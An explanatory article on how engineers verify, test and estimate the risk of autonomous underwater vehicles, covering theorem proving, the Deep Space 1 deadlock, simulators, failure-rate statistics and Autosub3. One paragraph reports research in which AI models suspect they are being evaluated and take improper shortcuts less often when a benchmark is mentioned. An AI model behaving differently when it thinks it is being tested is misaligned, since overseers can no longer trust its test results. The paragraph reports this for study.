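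Mitsch and colleagues checked the full proof, including curved paths, with the theorem prover KeYmaera. The proof covers every speed, obstacle position and value of b, A and ε, which no number of trial runs could do.

But each symbol in the formula also stands for an assumption. If weed fouls the propeller, the vehicle may no longer brake at rate b. If the computer hangs, the delay has no limit, so the stopping proof is worth little unless something else rules out a deadlock. The sensors also have to detect every obstacle before it comes within d. Before building anything, engineers can calculate that the AUV with a two-second delay has to slow to about 1.6 metres per second if its sonar only detects ice at 12 metres.

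The first three rows of the table assume still water. The last row assumes that a current carries the vehicle towards a wall of ice at 0.2 metres per second. Relative to the water, the ice is approaching, so the 18.9 metres in that row comes from Mitsch and colleagues' second theorem, which covers moving obstacles. This theorem guarantees only that the robot will have stopped before any contact. That may be enough on a factory floor, where the other machine should have stopped too. But an AUV that has stopped moving through the water keeps drifting until it touches the ice, and a slightly buoyant one also rises. The requirement for an AUV would have to include holding position or backing away.

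A vehicle that never moved would satisfy the stopping rule. Under an ice shelf, one that stopped in front of a ridge and waited there would avoid a collision but still be lost. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove that their robot can make progress, for example that it can reach a waypoint on a straight lane without obstacles. This proof needs further assumptions, such as a target area large enough for the robot to stop in. An AUV needs a similar requirement, that it reach its recovery point before its energy runs out. This requirement is in tension with the stopping rule, because every metre added to d makes the vehicle stop or turn back more often.

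### What the proofs for marine vehicles cover

The published proofs for real marine vehicles are more limited than the stopping theorem. *Towards Deductive Verification of Control Algorithms for Autonomous Marine Vehicles* (Foster, Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) studies a version of the Last Response Engine for the C-Worker 5, an uncrewed survey boat. Its model treats the boat as a single point with mass, leaves out crosswind and water resistance, and includes only fixed obstacles.

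One of their theorems shows that if a boat in normal mode is heading for a waypoint and an obstacle comes within a distance D, the controller switches to high-caution mode, lowers the target speed and keeps the requested heading close to the actual one. This establishes that the controller gives the right command, but much more would be needed to show that the boat misses the obstacle. Foster and colleagues call their paper work in progress and do not yet specify what the controller does in its avoidance mode.

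Their simplified controller also shows how a correct proof can miss a design error. According to their description, an obstacle on a collision course should trigger avoidance mode, and one that is merely close should trigger high-caution mode. The published program runs these two tests in sequence, so when an obstacle is both close and on a collision course, the second test overwrites the result of the first and leaves the boat in high-caution mode. The theorem is true of this program, but its proof could not reveal the problem because the theorem does not mention collision courses. An attempt to prove that a collision course always leads to avoidance would have failed and exposed the conflict.

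Wei and colleagues support three claims about how the pond AUV's controller behaves when the vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle: it enters high-caution mode, it then orders a speed of 0.1 metres per second, and it cannot deadlock. They support only the last claim with a proof, and for the other two they point to the parts of the design that implement them. All three claims depend on the sensors and the autopilot working, which the team has to justify separately, and the model has not yet been validated.

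The three claims form part of an assurance case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developers were following DO-178C, a certification standard for aircraft software, according to *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020). An operator who hears that the vehicle has "verified autonomy" should ask which properties the developers proved, because software that is free of deadlock can still steer the vehicle into a wall.

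Proofs also go out of date when the software changes. Wei and colleagues built a tool that repeats the checks and marks any part of the argument that is no longer supported. To demonstrate it, they introduced an error into the deadlock proof, and the tool flagged the claim that depended on that proof. Yan and colleagues automate more of the process, so engineers have to step in mainly when the requirements change.

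### The fault that reached Deep Space 1

In 1999, NASA's Deep Space 1 mission showed the risk of checking only part of the software. The spacecraft ran the Remote Agent, an experimental program that planned the spacecraft's activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues examined the program twice, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

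In April and May 1997, during development, a team used a model checker called SPIN on part of the Executive, the component that carried out the plans. Reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model took roughly 12 person-weeks. The checking took about a week, and individual runs finished within 20 seconds. It found five errors, which the programmers acknowledged testing would probably have missed. Four arose because tasks running at the same time could interrupt each other at the wrong moment.

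One of these errors was in a background task that looked for inconsistencies in the spacecraft's state. After each check, the task read a counter to see whether anything new had happened. If the counter had not changed, the task went to sleep until the next event. But if an event arrived after the task had read the counter and before it fell asleep, the task would sleep through it. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the two steps in a critical section, so that nothing could interrupt them.

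The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. The next morning, the ground team noticed that it had failed to order the ion engine to stop thrusting. Two tasks in the Executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. The cause was the same gap between a task checking a counter and going to sleep, but in a different part of the Executive, written after the 1997 analysis. The fault had not appeared in over 300 hours of system-level testing on the flight testbed. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) adds that the two tasks had raced each other thousands of times on the ground without locking up.

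Havelund's group then tested whether model checking could have found the fault. They received the source code on a Friday, knowing only that the problem involved communication between the planner and the Executive. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others built a model of them without being told where the error might be. By Sunday the model checker had found the deadlock. This is good evidence that the method can find such a fault, but weaker evidence that it would have done so before the flight, because the group knew there was something to find and several members recognised the pattern from 1997.

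The earlier analysis was a trial of the technique, and the team had neither the assignment nor the resources to cover the whole program. But once the team knew that this pattern was dangerous, reviewers could have searched all later code for places where a task checks a counter and then goes to sleep, which would have taken less work than a full analysis. A fault found in one component is a reason to check the others for it, including those written later.

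The ground team could still reach Deep Space 1. They queried the Executive, stopped the experiment and found the cause by late afternoon. The mission's managers decided against sending a fix because there had been too little time to test it, and they judged the fault unlikely to recur. That Friday, a new six-hour run completed the experiment's remaining objectives. If the same deadlock occurred in an AUV under ice, the thruster might keep following its last command, and only another part of the vehicle could intervene.

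### Why learned components are harder to verify

People wrote the Remote Agent's code line by line, but a learned component, such as a neural network that recognises obstacles in sonar images, gets its behaviour from training on data. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) explains why this fits badly with the rules for aircraft, which imply that safety-critical software always gives the same output for the same input. Adaptive software changes its own settings as it operates. Certification also relies on a human pilot to handle untested situations, and an AUV under ice has no pilot.

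Developers can meet the first objection by freezing the network before launch, so that it stops learning and the version under the ice is the one they checked. They still need a precise requirement to check it against. The natural one is that the network reports an obstacle whenever the sonar image shows ice within a certain distance. To prove this, someone would have to define exactly which pixel patterns show ice, for every ridge shape, angle and kind of noise. Nobody has such a definition, which is why engineers train a network on examples, and more powerful proof software would not supply one.

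A frozen network is a mathematical function, so engineers can prove properties of it when they can describe the inputs and the desired output exactly. For a recorded sonar image, they can try to prove that no pixel change below a certain size alters the network's answer. A successful proof rules out some erratic behaviour on nearly identical images, but it does not show that the answer was right or that the network will handle a ridge that looks different.

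More can be verified when a network receives a few measurements instead of an image. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) describes a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle along a pipeline. The researchers could verify that the vehicle stays safe under two conditions. The first limits its starting position and heading. The second fails if a fin jams and the vehicle can no longer turn as sharply as the model predicts. In the experiments, a fin had a 33% chance of jamming. When it did, the proof no longer applied, even though the network had not changed, and the vehicle was less likely to stay safe.

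Recent work lets engineers check more, but it doesn't supply the missing definition of ice. *ROVER* (2025) treats the program that controls a robot as a black box and checks its behaviour against requirements about what should happen over time. This suits a regulator or a buyer who cannot see inside the network. But without some knowledge of the network's internals, good behaviour in the cases examined doesn't establish what will happen in others. Yan and colleagues give the example of a robot that removes screws and adapts when it meets a new type. They want the proofs to run again after each adaptation so that the robot can reject an unsafe one. Their proofs apply to an explicit model of the control software, so they would not show that a network had identified the screw correctly.

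Designers usually put a simple, verified controller around the learned component. The network may propose any manoeuvre, but the vehicle carries it out only if the stopping rule allows it, and otherwise brakes. Mitsch and colleagues note that their safety conditions can check the decisions of other planning methods in this way. The proof then doesn't depend on how the network generated the proposal, so it holds however complex the network is.

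This works only if the simple controller has the correct distance to the obstacle. If a second network estimates that distance from sonar images, the original problem returns, because the proof assumes the estimate is correct. A safer design would use a basic sonar that times an echo without identifying what reflected it. The designers would also have to decide how the controller should treat a missing echo. If it counts as open water, the vehicle may drive into ice that reflects sound poorly. If it counts as an obstacle, a vehicle like Ran, whose upward-looking velocity log lost the ice beneath fractures, might stop at every fracture and never finish its survey. Choosing between these risks requires the operator's judgement about the mission, because a proof cannot settle which is more acceptable.

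### Proofs concern a model, and the vehicle is in the sea

Sceptics object that all of these results are about models. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) states that the guarantees hold at runtime only if the system and its environment behave as their models predict, which they may not do in uncertain environments. The underside of an ice shelf is among the most uncertain. Wei and colleagues accept the objection and argue that a proof about a model needs separate evidence that the model matches the real hardware and software.

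The model may also differ from the program. Havelund and colleagues simplified the Remote Agent's code by hand and did not prove that their simplifications preserved every error, so the model could have lacked a fault that the code contained. They conclude that engineers need to verify code as well as designs, because code always contains details that the design leaves out.

The objection defeats the claim that a proof guarantees the vehicle will come back, but it is much weaker against using proofs to remove particular kinds of fault. The 1997 model left out nearly everything about Deep Space 1, including its engine, its camera and the space around it, but every error the checker found in the model was also in the real code. A fault such as two tasks waiting for each other does not depend on whether the vehicle is in a laboratory, in orbit or under an ice shelf. It depends on timing so precise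 that ordinary tests may never produce it, whereas a model checker checks every possible order of events in its model.

Proofs also help engineers identify what they still have to measure. The stopping theorem depends on values for the vehicle's braking, the longest delay in its control system and the range at which its sonar detects ice. Engineers can measure the first two in a tank or on a workbench. The detection range depends on the ice, and a team may have to send a vehicle towards some to measure it.

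## Testing in simulation and at sea, and what a record without failures proves

Teams usually test an AUV in stages. First they run its software in a simulated sea, and then they connect the real vehicle to the simulation while it stands in a hangar. Next they put it in a tank or a harbour, then in open water with a ship nearby, and finally they send it on longer missions farther from help. Each stage adds something real, so it can reveal faults that the earlier stages could not:

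| Stage | What it adds | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The control software | Logic errors, bad mission plans, wrong reactions to simulated faults | Anything the simulated world leaves out |
| Real vehicle, simulated surroundings | Electronics and moving parts | Bad connections, a fin that turns the wrong way, slow responses | Leaks, wrong buoyancy, unexpected echoes |
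| Tank or harbour | Water | Shallow leaks, wrong ballast, poor steering or depth control | Failures under high pressure, navigation drift over long distances |
| Open water with a ship nearby | Depth, waves and currents | Pressure failures, drift, trouble with launch and recovery | Hazards found only under ice, slow wear |
| Longer, more remote missions | Time and distance | Battery trouble, slow leaks, rare combinations of events | Hazards of places where the vehicle has never been |

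A fault also does more damage the later in testing it is found. An engineer can rerun a simulation, but a fault at sea can ruin a whole expedition.

### The Autosub 5 simulator

In January 2023, the National Oceanography Centre took Autosub 5, an AUV about six metres long, to sea on the research ship *James Cook*. *How to Make Underwater Exploration with Autonomous Vehicles More Reliable* (Martin, 2024) reports that on the first attempt the vehicle failed to dive, kept trying, and could not receive messages over Wi-Fi. On the second attempt, it pitched up by about 60 degrees. The vehicle was damaged, the expedition ended without any data, and the centre also lost other expeditions planned for the area.

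Martin leads development of a simulator that the centre used while rebuilding the vehicle. It runs the same control software as Autosub 5, but connects it to virtual thrusters, fins and sensors. When the software orders a dive, a physics program calculates how the vehicle would move and sends back the matching sensor readings. The engineers replayed a failed dive and examined how the software reacts when the vehicle does not reach the expected minimum depth. They can also inject faults, such as a sensor that stops reporting, to see how the software responds.

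In the next stage, the real vehicle stood in the hangar while the simulator reproduced conditions at sea. Engineers could watch the fins and thrusters respond to a simulated mission, handle the vehicle and exchange messages with it. They also rehearsed complete mission plans in the simulator. One rehearsal produced unexpected data, so rehearsing is worthwhile even when nobody doubts the software.

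The team tested this work at sea in 2023, with the vehicle in the water on 13 of 22 days. The three software problems from January did not recur. The cameras and actuators caused trouble, but the navigation sensors and ballast did not. Martin estimates that without the simulator, the team would have lost 2.5 of the 13 days to repairs. He developed the simulator himself, and nobody ran the trials without it for comparison. Still, the estimate fits his broader judgement that the simulator helps most with software and least with electronics and mechanics.

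On a later deployment, Autosub 5 achieved its scientific objectives, but its batteries caught fire at a depth of 4,000 metres. Simulations usually represent a battery as little more than a number that falls as the vehicle uses energy, and such a simulation cannot reproduce a fire.

More detail would narrow this gap between simulator and sea, but engineers can only add the details they know about. The danger is greatest when the simulator and the control software share a mistaken assumption. If the people who programmed Ran had also built a simulated ice shelf with a smooth underside, the upward-looking velocity log would have received an echo on every run, and the runs would have seemed to confirm that the navigation worked. A team can look for such mistakes by simulating each sea trial afterwards and investigating any differences between how the simulated and real vehicles behaved.

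### Rehearsing a drive on Mars

Rover operators can use a simulator to check a specific plan just before they send it. In December 2025, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates NASA's Perseverance rover, did this for the first AI-planned drives on another planet. The AI was Anthropic's model Claude. According to NASA, it analysed images and slope data from orbit, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a path with waypoints, which are fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally do this work.

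A correction from Earth could arrive too late, so the engineers ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the second drive took two and a half hours. NASA's map shows the rover's actual track close to the planned one.

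NASA says the rehearsal was meant to ensure that the AI's instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. This was a narrower test than checking whether the route was safe. The twin could reveal a command that the rover would reject or misinterpret, but soft sand that looks firm from orbit would also look firm in the virtual terrain. The rover itself provided some protection, because it compares possible paths as it drives.

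An AUV team can rehearse its commands in the same way before a dive under ice. But satellites cannot photograph the underside of an ice shelf, so the team usually has a much poorer map and learns less from the rehearsal about whether the vehicle will fit through a gap.

### Searching for scenarios that cause failure

A simulator can run thousands of missions, but a person or a program has to choose which ones. In *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (2025), Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, discuss this problem for ships that avoid collisions without human help. Each scenario combines the positions, courses and speeds of other vessels with the weather and the ship's own condition, so the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with the number of factors that can vary.

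They describe an automated framework that deals with this by searching for scenarios the ship handles badly. One program generates a scenario, another simulates it, and a "test oracle", which decides whether a test has passed, scores the result. The search uses the scores to generate new scenarios similar to those in which the ship did badly. Ideally, it starts with situations a ship would meet within months and moves on to those it would meet once in a hundred years, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

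The oracle is a weak point because the international collision rules require a "safe speed" and action in "ample time" but leave these terms flexible to cover many situations. A program needs numbers, and researchers have proposed several ways to supply them, but the question remains unsettled. Vasanthan and colleagues therefore want experienced human testers to check samples of the automatic verdicts and run extra cases of their own. An AUV team faces the same difficulty with an instruction such as "keep a safe distance from the ice".

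This kind of search is very good at finding faults but misleading about how often they will occur. If the program keeps returning to narrow channels because the ship fails there, the ship will fail far more often in the tests than in service. Passing many scenarios in open water would make failures seem rarer than they are. To estimate a failure rate, a team needs a separate set of missions whose mix of conditions matches that in service.

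### From the dock to the open sea

An earlier vehicle in the Autosub series has one of the best published test records. *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, by Griffiths, Millard and colleagues, covers its first 240 missions, from 1996 to 2000. Before they had a vehicle, the engineers tested the parts that worried them most. They ran the motor in a chamber at 600 times atmospheric pressure and found that its ceramic bearings were too brittle. The replacement bearings had an estimated life of 600 hours, and when they failed, the motor kept working. The engineers also put the critical parts of the fin actuators through 110,000 cycles under pressure.

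In May 1996 the complete vehicle went into a laboratory tank, where the team found a few wiring faults. Within a month it was in Empress Dock in Southampton, which is 400 metres long and 9 metres deep. On the first day there, the team made seven runs on the surface to test the steering and two dives to 5 metres. Harbour trials, coastal trials and science missions followed:

| Missions | Dates and main locations | Average distance | Faults per mission |
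|---|---|---|---|
| 1–55 | June to October 1996: dock and harbour | 0.6 km | 0.04 |
| 56–88 | November 1996 to April 1997: harbour, dock and Scottish coast | 6.0 km | 0.39 |
| 89–122 | October to December 1997: Scottish coast, Florida | 7.1 km | 0.50 |
| 123–179 | March 1998 to May 1999: harbour, Bermuda, Scottish coast | 10.8 km | 0.23 |
| 180–216 | July to November 1999: North Sea, Scottish coast | 28.0 km | 0.13 |
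| 217–240 | March to June 2000: Scottish coast, Plymouth, Strait of Sicily | 36.2 km | 0.58 |

The vehicle had two faults in its first 55 missions. At that rate it would have had one more in the next 33, but it had 13. The rate rose because the missions became more demanding, not because the vehicle had become worse. The early missions were very simple, with programs averaging three lines. A later program ran to 97 lines, and the missions had become ten times longer.

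The fault rate then fell as the team repaired faults and improved its checklists, but it rose again in the last group. A new system for releasing a recovery float caused problems, and the emergency system dropped its weights several times for no reason. On the last two missions, the vehicle hit the seabed while following the terrain. The final collision trapped it under an overhanging cliff, and the team had to recover it with a remotely operated vehicle.

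A well-equipped trials site can reveal faults that a vehicle's own records would not show. In Plymouth Sound, an array of acoustic beacons on the seabed gives underwater vehicles an absolute position. At a demonstration there, reported in Marine Technology News' *UK Subsea Trials Site Completes First Major Test* (2026), two small AUVs navigated by the array alone, and an uncrewed surface vessel tracked and controlled one of them. Engineers can switch a vehicle to its own navigation and compare its estimated position with the one from the beacons.

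Supervised trials can also make a vehicle look better than it is. If the crew on the ship notices a wrong turn and sends a correction, the mission may be logged as a success. For a vehicle bound for the ice, the team should log every such correction as a failure, because nobody will be able to make one there.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a vehicle fails on a fraction p of its missions, and the outcome of one mission does not affect the others. The chance of n missions in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A vehicle that fails on 5% of its missions has a 21% chance of completing 30 without a failure. A team whose vehicle has that record therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 5%.

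To find out which rates the team can rule out, statisticians look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If missions are independent and equally likely to fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n missions without a failure is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty missions without a failure give an upper bound of 9.5%, and 299 lower it to 1%. At 24 hours each, 299 missions add up to nearly ten months under water. If one mission fails and the team leaves the system unchanged, it needs 473 missions in total, with no second failure, to reach the same 1% bound.

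The 95% does not mean that this particular vehicle has a 95% chance of failing on fewer than 9.5% of its missions. It describes the method, which gives a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. To get a probability for the vehicle itself, an operator has to say what he or she believed before the first mission. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the rates that were more likely to produce the clean record. The chance that the next m missions will also be clean is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ over all values of p, divided by the average of (1 − p)ⁿ, which comes to:

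(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

| Clean missions so far | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Chance that the next mission is clean | Chance that the next 30 are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 75% | 9% |
| 10 | 26% | 92% | 27% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% | 51% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 99% | 77% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 99.7% | 91% |

After 30 clean missions, the next one looks fairly safe, but the chance that the next 30 will all be clean is only 31/61, or just over half. On this reckoning, a clean record of any length gives about an even chance that the same number of further missions will all be clean. Ran had completed more than 40 missions under ice when it disappeared, and even a clean record of 40 would have left an upper bound of 7% on the chance of failure per mission.

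The first row would apply to Perseverance's two AI-planned drives if nobody knew anything else about them, but JPL's engineers had checked the commands and had driven the same rover for years. A uniform prior ignores such knowledge. It gives any vehicle a 50% chance of failing on its first mission, which is far too pessimistic for one that competent engineers have spent years building and testing part by part.

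### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible number of tests could show that they are. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical systems in airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement is reasonable because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

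Their main concern is design faults in software. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with 40 tonnes can be confident that it will carry 20, but software can work for two very similar inputs and fail for one that lies between them. A team therefore cannot assume that software will work in an untested situation because it worked in similar ones. Rare timing faults, like the deadlock on Deep Space 1, are especially easy to miss. A fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in 3,000 runs.

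Testing software until it fails, repairing the fault and repeating is a slow way to make it good enough, because reliability grows much more slowly than testing time. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, it had run for nearly twelve times as long, 74,364 units, but the estimated average had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054.

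Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. As engineers remove them, the remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, and testing can give confidence in the repair only if the software is run again for a long time.

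Butler and Finelli calculate how long a direct test would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure has to be about ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Even then, one failure would give only a rough estimate of the average time to failure.

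Mathematical models that extrapolate from past repairs don't make the testing feasible. Butler and Finelli applied one to an experimental program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the airliner requirement, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. They also reject running several separately written programs and voting on their outputs, because the calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently. Confirming this at such low failure rates would require the same impossible amount of testing.

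Butler and Finelli's argument, like Littlewood and Strigini's, is about what people can know from testing. Airliner software may be much more reliable than anyone can demonstrate.

### Replies to the argument

The argument has less force for most AUV operators because they can accept far higher risks. A 1% chance of losing the vehicle on a 24-hour dive is about one loss in 2,400 hours, some 400,000 times the rate allowed for an airliner's critical systems. Butler and Finelli would class it as "moderate reliability". Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest", but these operators need only a modest level. An operator who could accept a 5% failure rate would need 59 missions without a failure to support it by testing alone, which is a lot of work but possible.

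The acceptable failure rate depends on where the vehicle goes. If an autonomous underwater vehicle can hurt nobody and its owner can afford to lose it, a rate of a few percent may be acceptable. If the same vehicle shares a canal with passenger boats, the acceptable rate may be thousands of times lower, which is too low to demonstrate by testing alone. A company that operates hundreds of vehicles also has more reason to worry about small risks, although its fleet gathers evidence faster.

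A second reply is that operators rarely have to rely on testing alone, since they may also have proofs about the control software, measurements of the vehicle's parts and experience with similar vehicles. The NASA paper *Design for Validation* argues that engineers should design a system so that they can rigorously validate it. In particular, its reliability should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately.

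Under the stopping rule from the previous section, for example, the illustrative AUV with a two-second delay needs 16.3 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, but only 5.8 metres from 1 metre per second. If engineers don't know whether its sonar detects ice at 12 metres or at 40, the AUV may or may not be safe at the higher speed, and finding out could take many dives. At the lower speed it can stop in time either way, so the engineers don't need to know the exact range. However, the mission takes longer and uses more energy.

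Operators also need a way to combine such knowledge with a test record without fooling themselves. A conservative Bayesian calculation asks them to state only a belief they can defend, and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose that after studying the design, engineers put a 50% probability on the software having no fault that could lose the vehicle on a certain type of mission. They don't say how bad the software would be otherwise. The calculation therefore looks for the failure rate q that gives the lowest chance of success after 30 clean missions:

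[0.5 + 0.5(1 − q)⁶⁰] / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − q)³⁰]

If q were very high, the software would probably have failed already, and if it were very low, the next 30 missions would probably be safe anyway. The worst value is in between, about 2.9% per mission. Even then, the software has an 83% chance of getting through the next 30 missions, compared with 51% under the uniform prior. The result depends heavily on the engineers' initial belief. The chance is 97% if they start at 90%, and 48% if they start at 10%.

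That sensitivity is the method's main weakness, because the 50% must be based on something other than the 30 missions, which the calculation has already used. Confidence in the engineers' skill is a poor basis for a number. The figure also covers only software faults. A thruster can break on any mission, so the chance for the whole vehicle is lower.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining evidence seems to raise the level of reliability that people can validate, but not by enough for the extreme levels they were discussing. Three years later, in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, a paper for a European Space Agency workshop, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before operation. But for a mission with an acceptable risk of a few percent, combining evidence can replace dozens of dives that the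 team has no time to make.

### When missions are not independent

These calculations treat each mission as an independent trial. In practice, missions on the same expedition share a crew and spare parts, and often the same mistake affects several of them. Suppose that 30 clean missions come from three expeditions of ten dives each, and that the main danger is an error in calibrating the compass, which the team does once per expedition, before the first dive. The record then contains only three independent trials of the calibration, and three clean trials leave an upper bound of 63% on the probability of such an error. This is a realistic worry, since human error was the most common type of fault in Autosub's log.

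If a team runs one simulated mission a thousand times with identical settings, the software will usually do the same thing each time, so the team learns little more than it would from a single run. A thousand runs with different currents, ice shapes and sensor faults are much more informative, provided these vary as they do in real conditions. Even then, a very low failure rate in the simulator applies only to the simulated vehicle. The chance that the simulator leaves out something important can easily be larger than that rate, and more runs do not reduce that chance.

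### When the next mission is different

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a system in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert it into a figure for another environment. If a vehicle has completed 25 missions in open water and five under ice, all without failure, the strict calculation for ice uses only the five, and the upper bound on the probability of failure per mission is 45%.

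Open-water missions are good evidence about some of the faults that can occur under ice. Griffiths and colleagues found that Autosub's failures rarely had anything to do with its autonomy and were mostly faults that any complicated marine equipment can have. Many of these, such as a leaking seal, can develop in much the same way with or without ice overhead. But open-water missions provide hardly any evidence about hazards such as hitting an iceberg or losing an echo beneath a fracture in the ice.

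The ice also changes what counts as a failure. Autosub survived all 240 of its first missions, which gives a simple upper bound of 1.2% on the chance of losing it on a mission. Griffiths and colleagues reviewed the log and found seven missions, or 2.9%, with faults that would have led to its loss under ice, with a 95% upper bound of about 5.4%. The vehicle therefore looks far safer if nobody reconsiders what minor faults would mean under ice. If the emergency system drops its weights by mistake in open water, the team loses some weights and some time, but under an ice shelf it could lose the vehicle.

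Griffiths and colleagues warn that their count rests on judgement, so another engineer might have counted five missions or ten. The count is still much better evidence for judging a mission under ice than the vehicle's record of always returning from open water.

Some AI models may behave differently in a test because they suspect it is one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Such suspicion may or may not change what a model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which a related model took improper shortcuts in 34% of runs normally but in 7% when the prompt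 mentioned a benchmark, while its predecessor's rate barely changed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Test results for such a model could therefore make it look safer or less safe than it is in real use, and developers need to compare the two to find out which.

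### When the vehicle has changed

Strictly speaking, the mission count goes back to zero whenever the vehicle is changed, and few vehicles stay the same for 299 missions. Between 1996 and 2000, the Autosub team changed 30 to 40% of the vehicle's real-time control software, mostly to add functions. Griffiths and colleagues report that new or altered systems temporarily made the vehicle less reliable, as the trouble with the recovery float shows.

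After a change to the vehicle, a team can reasonably keep part of its record if it knows what the change affects. Discarding the whole record every time would give the team a strong reason never to repair anything. New camera software that runs on its own computer has little bearing on leaks or batteries, so the old missions still count as evidence about those. Even a small change to the program that decides when to turn back could affect every mission. Vasanthan and colleagues point out that the effect of an update on complex navigation software is hard to predict, and that the current rules for ships do not explicitly require new software tests after an update.

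Simulators are particularly useful at this point, since engineers can repeat every earlier test overnight and see whether the new version behaves differently. Identical results make it less likely that the update broke something, but they don't cover situations the old tests left out. The team can then repeat a few harbour and open-water trials that use the altered part before the vehicle goes back under the ice.

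## Estimating the risk of a particular mission

Past missions are a poor guide to one that is longer than most of them or goes somewhere new. The operator needs to estimate the probability of loss for that particular mission, which is the chance that the vehicle does not come back. One of the best-documented attempts to do this was for Autosub3, which the National Oceanography Centre sent under the floating ice of Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica in January 2009. The centre had developed its method after losing the previous vehicle, Autosub2, under another ice shelf in 2005.

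Autosub3 was almost seven metres long and could travel about 400 km on one set of batteries. Once it was more than 5 km under the ice, the ship lost all contact with it and left to work elsewhere until the programmed time of return (Jenkins, Dutrieux and colleagues, 2012, *Autonomous underwater vehicle exploration of the ocean cavity*). After any significant technical failure, the team would have lost the vehicle, worth several million euros, with no hope of recovery (McPhail, Furlong and colleagues, 2009, *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV*).

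### A limit from the owner, a list from the scientists

Brito and Griffiths describe a procedure for deciding whether a set of missions can go ahead in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*. The vehicle's owner, in this case the centre's director, first sets an acceptable probability of loss, based on what the vehicle costs to buy, run and replace. The lead scientist lists the missions and how far each would go in open water, under sea ice or under an ice shelf. Engineers then estimate the probability of losing the vehicle at some point during those missions. If the estimate is below the limit, the missions can go ahead. Otherwise the team has to reduce the risk or drop missions. Setting the limit first makes it harder to choose a limit to suit the estimate.

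Adrian Jenkins of the British Antarctic Survey listed a minimum and a desirable set of missions for Pine Island Glacier. Each set had two versions, because fast ice (sea ice attached to the coast or an ice shelf) might cover the water in front of the glacier. The director accepted a 10% chance of loss for the smallest set and 23% for the largest.

These limits allow only a small risk on each mission. If all the risk came from the ice shelf, a 10% limit on three missions there would allow about 3.5% for each. The director's 20% limit for a set with six such missions would allow nearly the same risk per mission.

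### What an old fault would have meant under ice

Autosub3 had completed 43 missions, all in open water, and had returned from every one. The engineers therefore could not estimate the risk of losing it under an ice shelf by counting how many earlier missions there had ended in loss. They did have a log of 67 faults.

The number of faults alone was not very informative. Autosub3 had 1.6 faults per mission, against 0.23 for Autosub2, but its missions averaged five times the length, and many were meant to test it severely. Autosub3's fault rate per kilometre was only about 30% higher, and neither rate measures how dangerous the faults were.

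The centre therefore asked experts to estimate the probability that each fault would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. On mission 426, for example, a configuration tool set a timer to 3 hours instead of 14, so the mission stopped early. The experts put the probability of loss from this fault at 0.1% in open water and 67% under an ice shelf.

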